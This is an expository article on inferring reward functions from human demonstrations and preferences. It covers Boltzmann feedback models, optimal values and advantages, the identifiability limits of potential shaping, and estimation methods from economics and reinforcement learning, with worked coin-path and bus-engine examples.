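# Learning from human feedback when the feedback model depends on estimated values, advantages and beliefs

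## Why must a learner estimate values and beliefs to interpret human feedback?

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system, the learner, infers what people want from their actions or stated preferences. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. People recognise a scrambled egg when they see one, but it is far from clear how to express success as a formula over the robot's sensors. Usually, either a demonstrator performs the task and the system records the actions, or a rater watches two short pieces of behaviour and states which is better. From these records the learner looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each step of behaviour a number for how much the person wants it for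 its own sake.

Inferring rewards from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have studied the same problem for decades under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the standard versions in the two fields are the same probabilistic model, and lists uses such as inferring workers' preferences from the job offers they accept. In all of these uses, the data include situations and actions but not rewards.

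The learner needs a feedback model, a formula for the probability of each possible choice given a reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that inference can't start without one, and that any formula simple enough to use will be wrong about people to some degree. Choices are hard to model largely because people act for the sake of what comes later. Someone may stand at a bus stop in the rain only because they want the ride. To interpret that choice correctly, the learner has to know that a bus is likely to come, what the ride is worth to the person, and whether they have seen the notice about the strike.

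### Rewards, values and advantages

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, an agent takes an action a, and a transition model gives the probability of each next state s′. A reward function r assigns a number to each step. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

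The value of a state under a policy, V, is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from that state onward. The action value, Q, is the same total when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. A star marks the values under the best possible policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out the standard definitions, which for optimal behaviour come to:

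Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V* of the next state)

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over the available actions

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The last quantity is the optimal advantage. It is zero for a best action and negative for any worse one, and its size is the expected loss from taking that action once and then behaving optimally.

Different reward functions can have the same optimal policies. For example, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where Φ is any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this never changes which policies are optimal. Shaping lowers Q* by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so the differences in Q* between actions stay the same, and a learner cannot tell from choices between actions whether the reward has been shaped.

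### Two ways to score a choice

People are inconsistent, so feedback models assign probabilities to their choices. Nearly all of these models use the Boltzmann choice rule, in which each option gets a score and the person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With two options, only the difference between the scores matters. The person picks the higher-scoring option with probability 73% if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, and equal scores give 50%. A coefficient that multiplies the scores sets how sharply the person discriminates between options; here it is 1 unless stated otherwise. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives one classical justification for the rule, from the literature on discrete choice. Suppose the person perceives each option's score plus a random error and picks whichever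 looks larger. If the errors are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann rule.

The learner then fits the reward function by maximum likelihood. It computes the probability of the feedback people gave under each candidate reward function and keeps the candidate that makes this probability largest. The choice rule doesn't specify which score to use, and the two most common scores require very different things of the learner.

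Christiano and colleagues scored a piece of behaviour by its partial return, the plain sum of the candidate rewards inside it. Their raters saw pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and the model gives the probability of preferring the first clip as

exp(sum of r over clip 1) / [exp(sum of r over clip 1) + exp(sum of r over clip 2)]

To evaluate this formula, the learner runs its current reward function over the recorded steps and adds up the results. It doesn't need a transition model, planning, or a prediction of what would have happened after the clip ended. This simplicity made it practical to fit a large neural network as the reward function, and the system learned behaviours such as a simulated backflip from about an hour of human time. The formula became the default. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) found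 it in nearly all the recent work it surveyed, and *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) still describes it as the assumption of most of the literature.

The same shortcut is poorly suited to demonstrations, because a single action often earns no reward by itself. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) therefore scores each action by its optimal action value, and models the demonstrator as taking action a in state s with probability proportional to the exponential of Q*(s, a). (Scoring by A* gives identical probabilities, because V*(s) is the same for every action and cancels.) The paper assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time.

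Q* depends on the reward function. Changing the candidate reward in one state may change the optimal values of every state that can lead there, so the learner must solve a planning problem before it can score the candidate. Ramachandran and Amir had already noted that this step takes a lot of computation. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a basic version of the method may have to repeat it thousands of times. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) gives this as the reason such methods had mostly been limited to small problems and a handful of hand-made features, and proposes using preferences to scale them up.

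### A coin and a path

A small example shows why the extra computation matters. A demonstrator at a junction can either pick up a coin worth 1 and stop, or walk down a path, without penalty, to a place worth R and stop. Over many trials, they take the path 73% of the time. The learner knows that the coin is worth 1 and that walking the path carries no penalty, and it must estimate R.

By the choice rule, a demonstrator who takes the path 73% of the time values it 1 higher than the coin. The coin's action value is 1, so the path's is 2. If the path always works and future rewards are not discounted, the path's action value equals R, so R = 2. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer by comparing candidate values of R. R = 1 predicts that the demonstrator takes the path 50% of the time, R = 3 predicts 88%, and R = 2 predicts the observed 73%.

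Every figure in that argument except the 73% came from an assumption. The table keeps the demonstrator's behaviour fixed and varies the learner's assumptions.

| The learner's assumption | Action value of the path | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| The path always works, no discounting | R | R = 2 |
| The path works half the time and otherwise leads nowhere | R/2 | R = 4 |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | R/2 | R = 4 |
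| The demonstrator discriminates twice as sharply | R, but now only 0.5 above the coin | R = 1.5 |
| The future counts for nothing | the path's own reward | the path itself is worth 2; R could be anything |

More data will not show which of these rows is correct. A million trials would give a much more precise estimate of the 73%, but every row would still fit as well as before.

Suppose the first row is true but the learner has settled on the second. Its R is too high and its view of the path is too pessimistic, but these errors cancel at the junction because half of 4 is 2. The learner makes a mistake when it uses the reward somewhere else. Given a choice between a sure 3 and a guaranteed trip to the place, it will choose the trip, which the person values at only 2.

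The last row shows a different error. If the learner assigns 2 to the path and 0 to the place, it has found a potential-shaped version of the true reward (with Φ = 2 at the place and 0 elsewhere), so it will still walk the path when it should. But it now treats walking the path as rewarding in itself. If the place closes to visitors, the person will lose interest in the path, while the learner will keep walking it for the reward of 2.

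A learner that uses partial return falls under this last row whenever a clip ends before the payoff. Suppose raters compare a clip of a robot taking the coin with a clip of a robot walking the path and arriving. With the true rewards the sums are 1 and 0, so the formula predicts that only 27% of raters will choose the path, however large R is. If 73% choose it because they can see where it leads, the learner can fit their choices only by assigning the walk a reward of 2. Assmus and colleagues raise the same objection, using the example of a robot that moves toward a goal in one clip and away from it in another, at the same average distance. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that raters judge unfinished behaviour by imagining its likely outcome. Both arguments rest on plausible cases, but the cases are hard to dismiss.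 The problem disappears when raters compare complete episodes, because nothing follows the last step.

### What the learner has to estimate

A feedback model that depends on more than the recorded steps requires quantities that the learner isn't given. The three kinds are optimal values and advantages, values under the learner's current policy, and the person's beliefs.

The Boltzmann model of demonstrations and the regret model of preferences both use optimal values and advantages. In the regret model, raters favour the segment whose actions lose the least value compared with optimal actions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) names regret and partial return as the two mainstream preference models. Optimal values and advantages depend on the task and the reward, not on how well anyone currently performs. The learner could calculate them exactly if it had the true reward,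 an accurate transition model and enough computing time. Usually it lacks the reward by definition and is short of the other two.

A learner needs to estimate values under its current policy when people judge its behaviour against what they have come to expect of it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge this way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and to rate each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third, every participant saw the same alright performance, in which the dog avoided the green squares by a roundabout route. People who had watched a bad dog gave the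 first step of that round an average of +9.8, while those who had watched an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8.

If the ratings had tracked Q* or A*, the three averages should have agreed, since the step was the same each time. Only the bad-dog group differed reliably from the others, so the result does not support a fine gradation, but a change of sign is enough to mislead a learner that treats each rating as a fixed judgment of the action. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage under the current policy, which is how much better the action is than what the learner would normally do. That explains why trainers often praise a new trick warmly and stop once it is routine. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) uses this point to divide feedback models into policy-dependent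 and policy-independent ones. It places TAMER, an earlier system, in the policy-independent group because TAMER treats a trainer's ratings as values under a fixed ideal policy.

Under a policy-dependent model of feedback, the trainer must estimate the learner's policy from its actions because the trainer cannot observe the policy directly. The learner knows its own policy but must estimate the policy's value, which depends on a reward the learner does not know.

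Finally, the learner must estimate the person's beliefs about how the world works and what has just happened. If a demonstrator at the junction has heard that the path floods half the time and still takes it 73% of the time, the place must be worth 4 to them. A learner with a perfect map, on which the path never floods, will infer 2. It gets this wrong because it interprets the choice using its own map, when the demonstrator chose using values based on less accurate beliefs. Similarly, a rater whose video cuts out before the robot drops the egg judges the episode they think took place.

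Some preference models account for this. The bootstrapped return model adds the person's own estimate of the value of the segment's last state to the partial return. Assmus and colleagues use a similar model, in which the rater adds up the discounted rewards before the final step and then adds an estimate of the final action's value under the policy being shown. They write that estimate as the true value plus an error, and assume only that the error stays within a fixed bound, so it may be as unhelpful as possible within that bound. This is a sensible precaution because averaging over many raters removes ordinary noise but not an error they share, such as one caused by a false rumour about flooding.

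### The circle

Interpreting feedback this way seems circular, because the learner needs the reward to compute the values and needs the values to infer the reward.

A learner can estimate rewards and values together, much as one solves two equations in two unknowns. One equation relates values to rewards through the transition model, and the other relates values to the human's choices through the feedback model. Because those choices are observed rather than derived from the learner's estimates, the reasoning is not inherently circular. In the coin world, the learner could start without knowing either R or the path's action value and still find the only pair that satisfies both equations.

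This is legitimate because each candidate reward has exactly one set of optimal values. Kang proves uniqueness for a softened form of Q*, in which a smooth function replaces the maximum over actions. For a fixed reward, one can start from any guess at the action values and repeatedly replace each guess with the reward plus the discounted value that the guesses imply for the next state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 less than 1% of the original error is left after 44 rounds, and every starting guess converges to the same values. The same is true of the ordinary, unsoftened values.

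Many rewards can fit the same choices, including potential-shaped versions of the same reward, so the learner needs outside information to pick one. For preferences between single actions, a standard remedy, described by Zeng and colleagues, is to fix the reward of one reference action in advance. In the example, the coin and the knowledge that the path is free provide this information.

A learner can also go round the circle the other way. Bajgar and colleagues propose action values first and read the rewards off them, using the definition of Q* rearranged:

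r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected V* of the next state)

Computing rewards from proposed values takes a subtraction and an average, whereas computing values from rewards requires solving a planning problem. For example, if the learner proposes an action value of 2 for the path and a value of 2 for the place it leads to, the path's reward comes out as 0, which agrees with what the learner knows. If it instead proposes a value of 0 for the place, the path's reward comes out as 2, which contradicts what the learner knows.

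Either way, the learner must recompute action values for each candidate R. Suppose it computes the path's action value once, for a first guess of R = 1, and reuses it for R = 2, 3 and 4. The predicted share of path-takers is then 50% for every candidate, so the likelihood is flat and the demonstrator's choices don't affect the estimate of R.

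## How is a reward inferred from demonstrations when the likelihood needs optimal values?

Recomputing the action values for each candidate reward takes one line of arithmetic at the junction with the coin and the path, but it takes a full planning run when there are thousands of states. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have found several ways to reduce this computation. Each needs something extra, which may be more data, a model of how states change, or an assumption about the reward that the demonstrations can't test.

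### One model, two derivations

Nearly all of these methods assume that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann rule, which economists derive from hidden payoffs. They suppose that on each occasion every action carries a small extra payoff that the person can see and the observer can't. For example, a driver who wants coffee today has a reason to take the route past the café. The person always takes the best action, so the choice is random only to the observer. If the hidden payoffs are independent and Gumbel-distributed (here with mean zero), the choices follow the Boltzmann rule, as they do with Gumbel errors of perception.

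The hidden payoffs also change what the future is worth. In the next state the person will again see that day's extras before choosing, and so will do better on average than the best action's value alone would suggest. For Gumbel draws this average has a simple formula, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and the model comes down to three lines:

V*(s) = ln [sum over actions of exp Q*(s, a)]

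Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V* of the next state)

probability of a in s = exp[Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]

The first two lines together are the soft Bellman equation. Both fields keep the symbols Q* and V* for these soft values. The ordinary versions use the largest Q* over actions in place of the logarithm.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning version, has no hidden payoffs. The demonstrator randomises on purpose and receives a bonus at every step equal to the entropy of its choice probabilities, which is largest when all choices are equally likely. Maximising reward plus bonus leads to the same three lines. Kang proves that, when the hidden payoffs and the bonus are on matching scales, any reward function produces the same values, choice probabilities and distribution of recorded behaviour in both models. The likelihood is therefore also the same, and its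 logarithm is the sum of Q*(s, a) − V*(s) over the recorded steps.

In the junction example, the coin is worth 1 and the path is worth 2. The ordinary value of the junction is 2, and its soft value is ln(e¹ + e²), or 2.31. In the economist's reading, the extra 0.31 is the average gain from choosing after seeing the day's hidden payoffs. In the entropy version, the demonstrator gets an average of 1.73 from the two options plus an entropy bonus of 0.58, for a total of 2.31. In both versions, the demonstrator takes the path with probability exp(2 − 2.31), or 73%.

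Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see no clear reason why people should care how random their own policy is, which makes the entropy bonus doubtful as psychology. But the same formula can be derived without assuming that people care about this. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) described each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of turns. They chose the most random policy among those whose expected feature totals match the demonstrator's, so as to assume as little as possible beyond the data. The result is the softmax policy above, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints.

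The same weights maximise the likelihood. At each step, the gradient is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the totals that the current weights predict. If recorded drivers use more motorway than predicted, the learner raises the weight on motorway. According to Rawat and Rust, an early version of this method predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes by Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

### Planning inside the fit

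The direct approach is to solve the soft Bellman equation again for each candidate reward. The economist John Rust did this in 1987, in a study of when a bus company replaces its engines. In his nested fixed point algorithm, an outer loop searches over reward parameters, such as how fast running costs rise with mileage. For each candidate, an inner loop computes the soft values, which determine the choice probabilities and the likelihood. Classic maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning has the same structure, but after solving for the values it also computes or simulates which states the resulting policy would visit, in order to get the predicted feature totals.

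This method is hard to improve on statistically, because it gives an ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate, but its inner loop can take a lot of computation. Repeated substitution needs 44 rounds when γ is 0.9, 459 when it is 0.99, and about 4,600 when it is 0.999. Newton's method needs only a few rounds, but according to Rawat and Rust, the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. The number of states itself grows exponentially with the number of variables, so ten variables with twenty levels each give about ten trillion states.

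The inner loop also requires the probability of every next state. Outside textbook problems, the learner has to estimate these probabilities from data, and an error in them affects the values computed for every candidate reward.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Ramachandran and Amir, solves the planning problem inside a sampling loop. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions. At each step, it proposes a small change to the current reward, solves for the new action values, and accepts or rejects the change according to how it alters the prior times the likelihood. The accepted rewards form a sample from the posterior distribution. This is useful when many rewards fit the demonstrations, because the learner gets a spread of answers rather than a single arbitrary one. However, if two rewards predict the same choices, demonstrations can't shift the odds between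 them, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

The economists Imai and colleagues (2009) reduce the computation needed for sampling by updating the value estimates a little with each draw instead of fully solving the planning problem. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, say this method takes about as much computation as a model that ignores the future, although it still requires transition probabilities.

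Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood differs from the shared model only in applying the softmax rule to ordinary action values. Rawat and Rust interpret this as treating randomness as error by someone who plans as if they will never err again. They also note that it favours routes with fewer branches. Suppose one park gate leads to a single bench and another to two benches, and a walker values every bench at 2. With ordinary values, both gates are worth 2, so the single bench gets half the visits and the other two get a quarter each. With soft values, the second gate is worth 2 + ln 2, and each bench gets a third of the visits.

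The choice between ordinary and soft values changes the inferred reward. If the walker uses the gates equally often, a learner with ordinary values infers that the best bench behind each gate is equally good. A learner with soft values infers that if the lone bench is worth 2, the paired benches are worth only 1.31 each. Soft values make sense if the walker might prefer either paired bench on a given day, but they count the same bench twice if the two are interchangeable.

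Su and Judd (2012) removed the inner loop by using constrained optimisation. A solver adjusts the reward parameters and the values together to maximise the likelihood, subject to the soft Bellman equation. The equation has to hold only at the end, so the solver doesn't compute exact values for rewards it will discard. However, the problem is much larger because every value is an unknown, and the method still requires a transition model.

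Su and Judd reported that constrained optimisation was much faster than the nested method. Rawat and Rust dispute this, attributing the gap to slow repeated substitution in the nested runs. They say that with Newton's method the two take about equally long, and that the nested method is faster on large samples. Rust has a stake in the dispute because he invented the nested method, and he co-wrote the 2016 rebuttal on which this argument rests. But the explanation is specific and fits how slowly repeated substitution converges when γ is near 1. Kang and colleagues still credit constrained optimisation with a significant gain in speed, but agree that it doesn't scale to many state variables, which matters more than the disputed difference in speed.

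### Reading value differences off choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller (1993) noticed that some of the values are already in the data. Divide the probability of one action by the probability of another in the same state, and V* cancels:

ln [probability of a / probability of b] = Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)

If a person chooses *a* 80% of the time and *b* 20% of the time, the log-odds of *a* over *b* are ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The learner gets this number by counting choices, without planning, a transition model or a candidate reward.

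What it has, though, is a gap in total value, and total value includes the future. Rearranging the definition of Q* gives the gap in reward:

r(s, a) − r(s, b) = [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)] − γ × [expected V* after a − expected V* after b]

If nothing follows the choice, the last bracket is zero and the answer is 1.39. Zeng and colleagues treat this case for language models, where a whole response counts as one action. In most other settings the bracket matters. Suppose a bus engine is either new or old. If the manager keeps it, the bus has an old engine in the next period, and if the manager replaces it, the bus has a new one. The manager keeps an old engine 80% of the time and replaces it 20%. If new and old engines had equally good prospects, keeping would be better by 1.39 in the current period. If a new engine is worth 2 more than an old one and γ is 0.9, keeping must be better by 1.39 + 0.9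 × 2 = 3.19 in the current period to offset the worse future.

Hotz and Miller's second step is to get the future values from the frequencies as well. The learner can look up the person's later choices in the record, so it doesn't have to compute the best policy's choices as a planner would. It also needs the average hidden payoff that comes with each choice, which under the Gumbel assumption is minus the logarithm of the action's frequency. That is 0.22 for the 80% action and 1.61 for the 20% action. The average is higher for the rarer action, replacing the engine, because the manager chooses it only on days when something unseen favours it. Once the later choices and hidden payoffs are known, the learner can find V* by solving a system of linear equations, with no maximisation.

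Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, brought this to robotics. Solving the linear system means inverting a matrix built from the choice frequencies and the transition model. The matrix doesn't depend on the reward, so the learner inverts it once and then computes the values for any candidate reward by multiplication. On simulated navigation benchmarks, the method ran up to five times as fast as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and recovered rewards of the same quality. The speedup was larger on problems where ordinary planning converges slowly.

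This faster method relies on accurate action frequencies, and Sharma and colleagues say that it needs a large set of demonstrations. Its estimates are least reliable for rare actions. Suppose the log covers 50 periods with a new engine, and the manager replaced it in one of them. The estimated value of keeping the engine then exceeds that of replacing it by ln 49, or 3.89. With one more replacement, the difference would have been 3.18, and with none it would have been infinite. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced the problem by repeatedly fitting a reward, using it to compute smoother choice probabilities, and fitting again. Rawat and Rust report that if the iterations converge, the estimate equals the one from the nested method, and newer estimators add a correction for first-stage errors.

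The inversion also requires a transition model for every possible future state. Kang points out that in high dimensions, the amount of data needed to estimate this model grows as badly as the nested method's computing time. In that case, the inversion saves computing time but needs a large dataset instead.

### What one known reward buys

Even exact choice frequencies and an exact transition model don't determine the reward. The bus example has four rewards, for keeping and replacing an engine in each of two states, but only two independent choice frequencies. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that, for a fixed transition model and discount factor, two reward functions give the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by potential shaping. The choices therefore leave one number per state, the potential, undetermined.

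They also showed how to supply it. Suppose that in every state the learner knows the reward of one action, the anchor. The frequencies give the gaps between the anchor and the other actions, and the anchor's own Bellman equation gives the level:

V*(s) = r(s, anchor) + γ × (expected V* after the anchor) − ln [probability of the anchor in s]

The unknown reward doesn't appear in this equation. As Kang shows, the equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason that the equation for ordinary values does, and from that solution, V*, the learner can compute every Q* and then every reward.

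In the bus example, replacement is the natural anchor because the price of an engine is known from the invoice. Suppose replacement costs 6 in either state, and the manager replaces new engines 2% of the time and old ones 20% of the time. Replacement also leads to the same state from both, so their values differ only through the last term, which makes the value of having a new engine higher by ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30. The reward for keeping an old engine is then −6 + 1.39 + 0.9 × 2.30 = −2.54, and the reward for keeping a new one is −6 + 3.89 + 0.9 × 2.30 = −0.04. Running an old engine therefore costs the company about 2.5 per period, while running a new one costs almost nothing.

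The first row of the table shows this result. The other two rows come from different assumptions and reproduce the manager's recorded choices just as exactly. The last column shows what happens when only second-hand engines are for sale, so replacing an old engine puts another old engine in the bus.

| Assumption | Keep new | Replace new | Keep old | Replace old | Predicted replacement of old by old |
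|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing costs 6 in both states | −0.04 | −6 | −2.54 | −6 | 3.1% |
| Replacing costs 6 for a new engine, 7 for an old one | 0.86 | −6 | −2.64 | −7 | 1.3% |
| Each reward is the log of the action's frequency | −0.02 | −3.91 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 20% |

Rawat and Rust include the bottom row as a warning. Rewards equal to the log frequencies of the actions always fit perfectly, whatever the person wants, because they make V* zero in every state and each action's value equal to its log frequency. These rewards only describe the person's habits, so a learner that uses them predicts that the manager will keep replacing a fifth of the old engines even if the replacements are no better.

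Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because a reward with the anchor fixed can still represent any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and may give wrong predictions. The table is consistent with both. As long as engines age and sell as before, all three rows give the same behaviour. An anchor that is wrong by the same amount in every state is also harmless, because it adds a constant to every reward. A wrong anchor does harm when its error varies between states, as in the middle row, and the learner has to act or predict under new transitions.

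How much this matters depends on what the reward will be used for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an inference culture in economics, where the goal is to understand the world, with a control culture in reinforcement learning, where the goal is to act in it. An economist needs the anchor to predict how car owners would respond to a tax that has never existed, but an engineer who wants a robot to copy a demonstration in the same kitchen can often do without it.

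Some anchors are plausible. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of readers of fiction sold by the chapter. A reader can always stop, and gets nothing more from the story after stopping, so Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping to zero. It is harder to find an action whose reward can be fixed this plausibly in every state of a household or a hospital.

Observing the person under a different set of transitions can replace the anchor. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. In the bus example, data from a few months in which the company installed second-hand engines would distinguish between the rows of the table. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, from Fu and colleagues (2018), instead assumes that the reward depends only on the state. This would be false for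 the bus company, which pays for an engine only when it buys one. Even when the assumption holds, Kang finds that the method recovers the reward up to a constant only under further conditions, including deterministic transitions.

### Fitting action values directly

A learner can also avoid planning by starting from action values and computing the rewards from them, as Bajgar and colleagues do. When a neural network represents Q*, the learner adjusts the network until the softmax of its outputs matches the demonstrations, then computes the rewards.

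IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, works this way. Its objective is the average inferred reward along the demonstrations, minus the soft value of the starting states, minus a penalty on large rewards. Kang shows that the first two terms add up to the average log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices. Their sum therefore doesn't depend on the overall level of the action values in each state. For example, adding 5 to both action values for an old engine changes the inferred rewards but not the fit.

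Only the penalty distinguishes between such rewards, and it is lower for smaller rewards whether or not they are true. Every reward in the bottom row of the bus table is smaller in magnitude than its counterpart in the top row, so the penalty favours the log frequencies in the bottom row even if the top row is the true reward.

Any set of action values satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward that the learner computes from them, but it need not satisfy the equation for the reward that the person had. This explains an apparent contradiction about IQ-Learn. Kang writes that its values satisfy the equation by construction, while Kang and colleagues warn that they may not, so that computing a reward from them is invalid. The first statement concerns the learner's reward, and the second concerns the person's.

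Offline maximum-likelihood methods, such as Siliang Zeng and colleagues' 2023 method, return to an explicit reward network. As Kang describes the procedure, the learner first fits a transition model to the recorded data. It then plans approximately inside that model for the current reward, adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more likely, and repeats. A penalty discourages the planner from entering situations that the data hardly cover, where an inaccurate model might otherwise make large rewards seem attainable. This is useful because a demonstrator who drives well leaves few records of what happens off the road. But the method keeps the nested loops from 1987, and its convergence guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in known features.

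Kang and colleagues combine direct fitting with the anchor. Their estimator minimises the sum of two losses. One is the usual negative log-likelihood, which fixes the gaps between actions in each state. The other applies only to steps where the person took the anchor action, and is the square of

r(s, anchor) + γ × (expected V* of the next state) − Q*(s, anchor)

The second loss fixes the level. In the bus example, it would replace the known engine price, while the likelihood would set the gaps at 1.39 and 3.89. Neither loss contains an unknown reward, so the learner can minimise both in a single fit.

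The difficulty is the expected value of the next state, because the data contain only one next state per step. Squaring an error based on a single draw inflates it. Suppose a replacement engine is equally likely to be good or bad, and the resulting states are worth 2 and 0, for an average of 1. With γ at 0.9, even a correct Q* misses each outcome by 0.9, which gives a squared error of 0.81. A learner that minimises the squared error can wrongly reduce it by moving the values of good and bad engines closer together, and more data don't correct this.

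Kang and colleagues remove the excess with a second network that learns to predict the average V* of the next state from the current state and action. The learner uses this prediction to estimate how much of the squared error comes from chance, then subtracts that part. It trains the two networks in alternation. Computing the reward then takes little extra computation, since it is Q* minus γ times the second network's prediction. When transitions are deterministic, there is no excess, and fitting Q* doesn't require the correction.

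They prove that the error in Q* shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps, provided the network can represent the true values and its outputs respond to training in a well-behaved way. In their simulations of the bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, the method matched or beat the alternatives. These results are good evidence about the computation but none about the anchor, because the experimenters already knew the true reward, having written it into the simulation.

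The table compares the methods by what they compute.

| Method | What the learner estimates | Main computation | Requires a transition model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point; classic maximum entropy | Reward parameters | Full planning at every fitting step | Yes |
| Bayesian | A distribution over rewards | Full planning at every sampling step | Yes |
| Constrained optimisation | Reward parameters and all values together | One large problem with a constraint for every value | Yes |
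| Choice-frequency inversion | Value gaps, then reward parameters | One linear system, reused for every reward | Yes |
| Offline maximum likelihood | A transition model and a reward network | Approximate planning at every fitting step | Yes, learned from the log |
| IQ-Learn | Action values | One fit | No, uses recorded next states |
| Kang and colleagues | Action values and average next-state values | One fit with two alternating networks | No, uses recorded next states |

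Rewards can now be inferred from demonstrations in some very large problems. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Roads are a favourable case because a turn nearly always leads where the map shows, and the system recommends routes on the same network that the drivers used.

Methods that leave out the transition model still make assumptions about transitions. Rawat and Rust stress that such methods rely on what economists call rational expectations, meaning they treat the recorded next states as what the person expected when choosing. If a demonstrator believes a false rumour about flooding, the reward these methods infer is just as misleading as the one inferred by a learner with a map.

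## What if people prefer the behaviour closest to optimal?

Knox and colleagues also use optimal values to model preferences. In their model, raters usually prefer the segment with less regret, meaning its actions give up less value relative to the best available actions.

### What a segment gives up

When every action has a single possible result, the formula is

regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

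A segment's regret is the highest return possible from its starting point, minus the highest total return still possible once the segment has been followed. Raters then choose between segments by the Boltzmann rule, with negative regret as each segment's score.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the model with a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Consider two segments of two steps each, one in which the agent walks toward the goal and one in which it walks away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose both start five steps from the goal, so that V* at the start is −5. The first segment ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore gives a 98% chance that a rater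 prefers the walk toward the goal.

The models can also predict opposite preferences. In one clip a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in another a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because only the second contains a penalty. Regret predicts that they will prefer the second if the scrape was the best outcome the car could still reach.

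When chance affects the result, this formula mixes up luck and judgement. Consider a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins 9 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe option is optimal and V* is 0. By the formula above, a gamble that happens to win has a regret of −9, which would make it better than optimal, and one that loses has a regret of 10. Knox and colleagues remove the luck by replacing what happened after each action with what the action was worth on average:

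regret = sum over the steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

This is the negative of the sum of the optimal advantages, and it matches the simpler formula when nothing is random. The gamble now has a regret of 0.5 whether it wins or loses.

The model therefore predicts that raters are indifferent between a winning lottery ticket and a losing one, which is hard to believe of most people. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question. They suggest keeping the simpler formula for raters who judge outcomes, even when chance affects the result.

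### What unlimited preferences would reveal

The main theoretical argument for regret is a theorem about identifiability. Suppose raters compare every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, infinitely often, and choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time. Then any reward function that fits these preferences perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true one.

A segment has zero regret if all of its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The preferences rank segments by regret, so the optimal ones rank highest. A reward function that reproduces the preferences must rank the same segments highest, and together these segments contain every optimal action in every state. This proof holds whether or not raters make errors, and it doesn't require the learner to know the discount factor in advance.

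The theorem guarantees optimal behaviour in the environment where the raters made their comparisons. It doesn't guarantee that the learner recovers the reward itself, because potential shaping changes the reward but leaves every regret unchanged. A learner that moves to an environment with different transitions therefore has the same problem as the one that studied the bus company.

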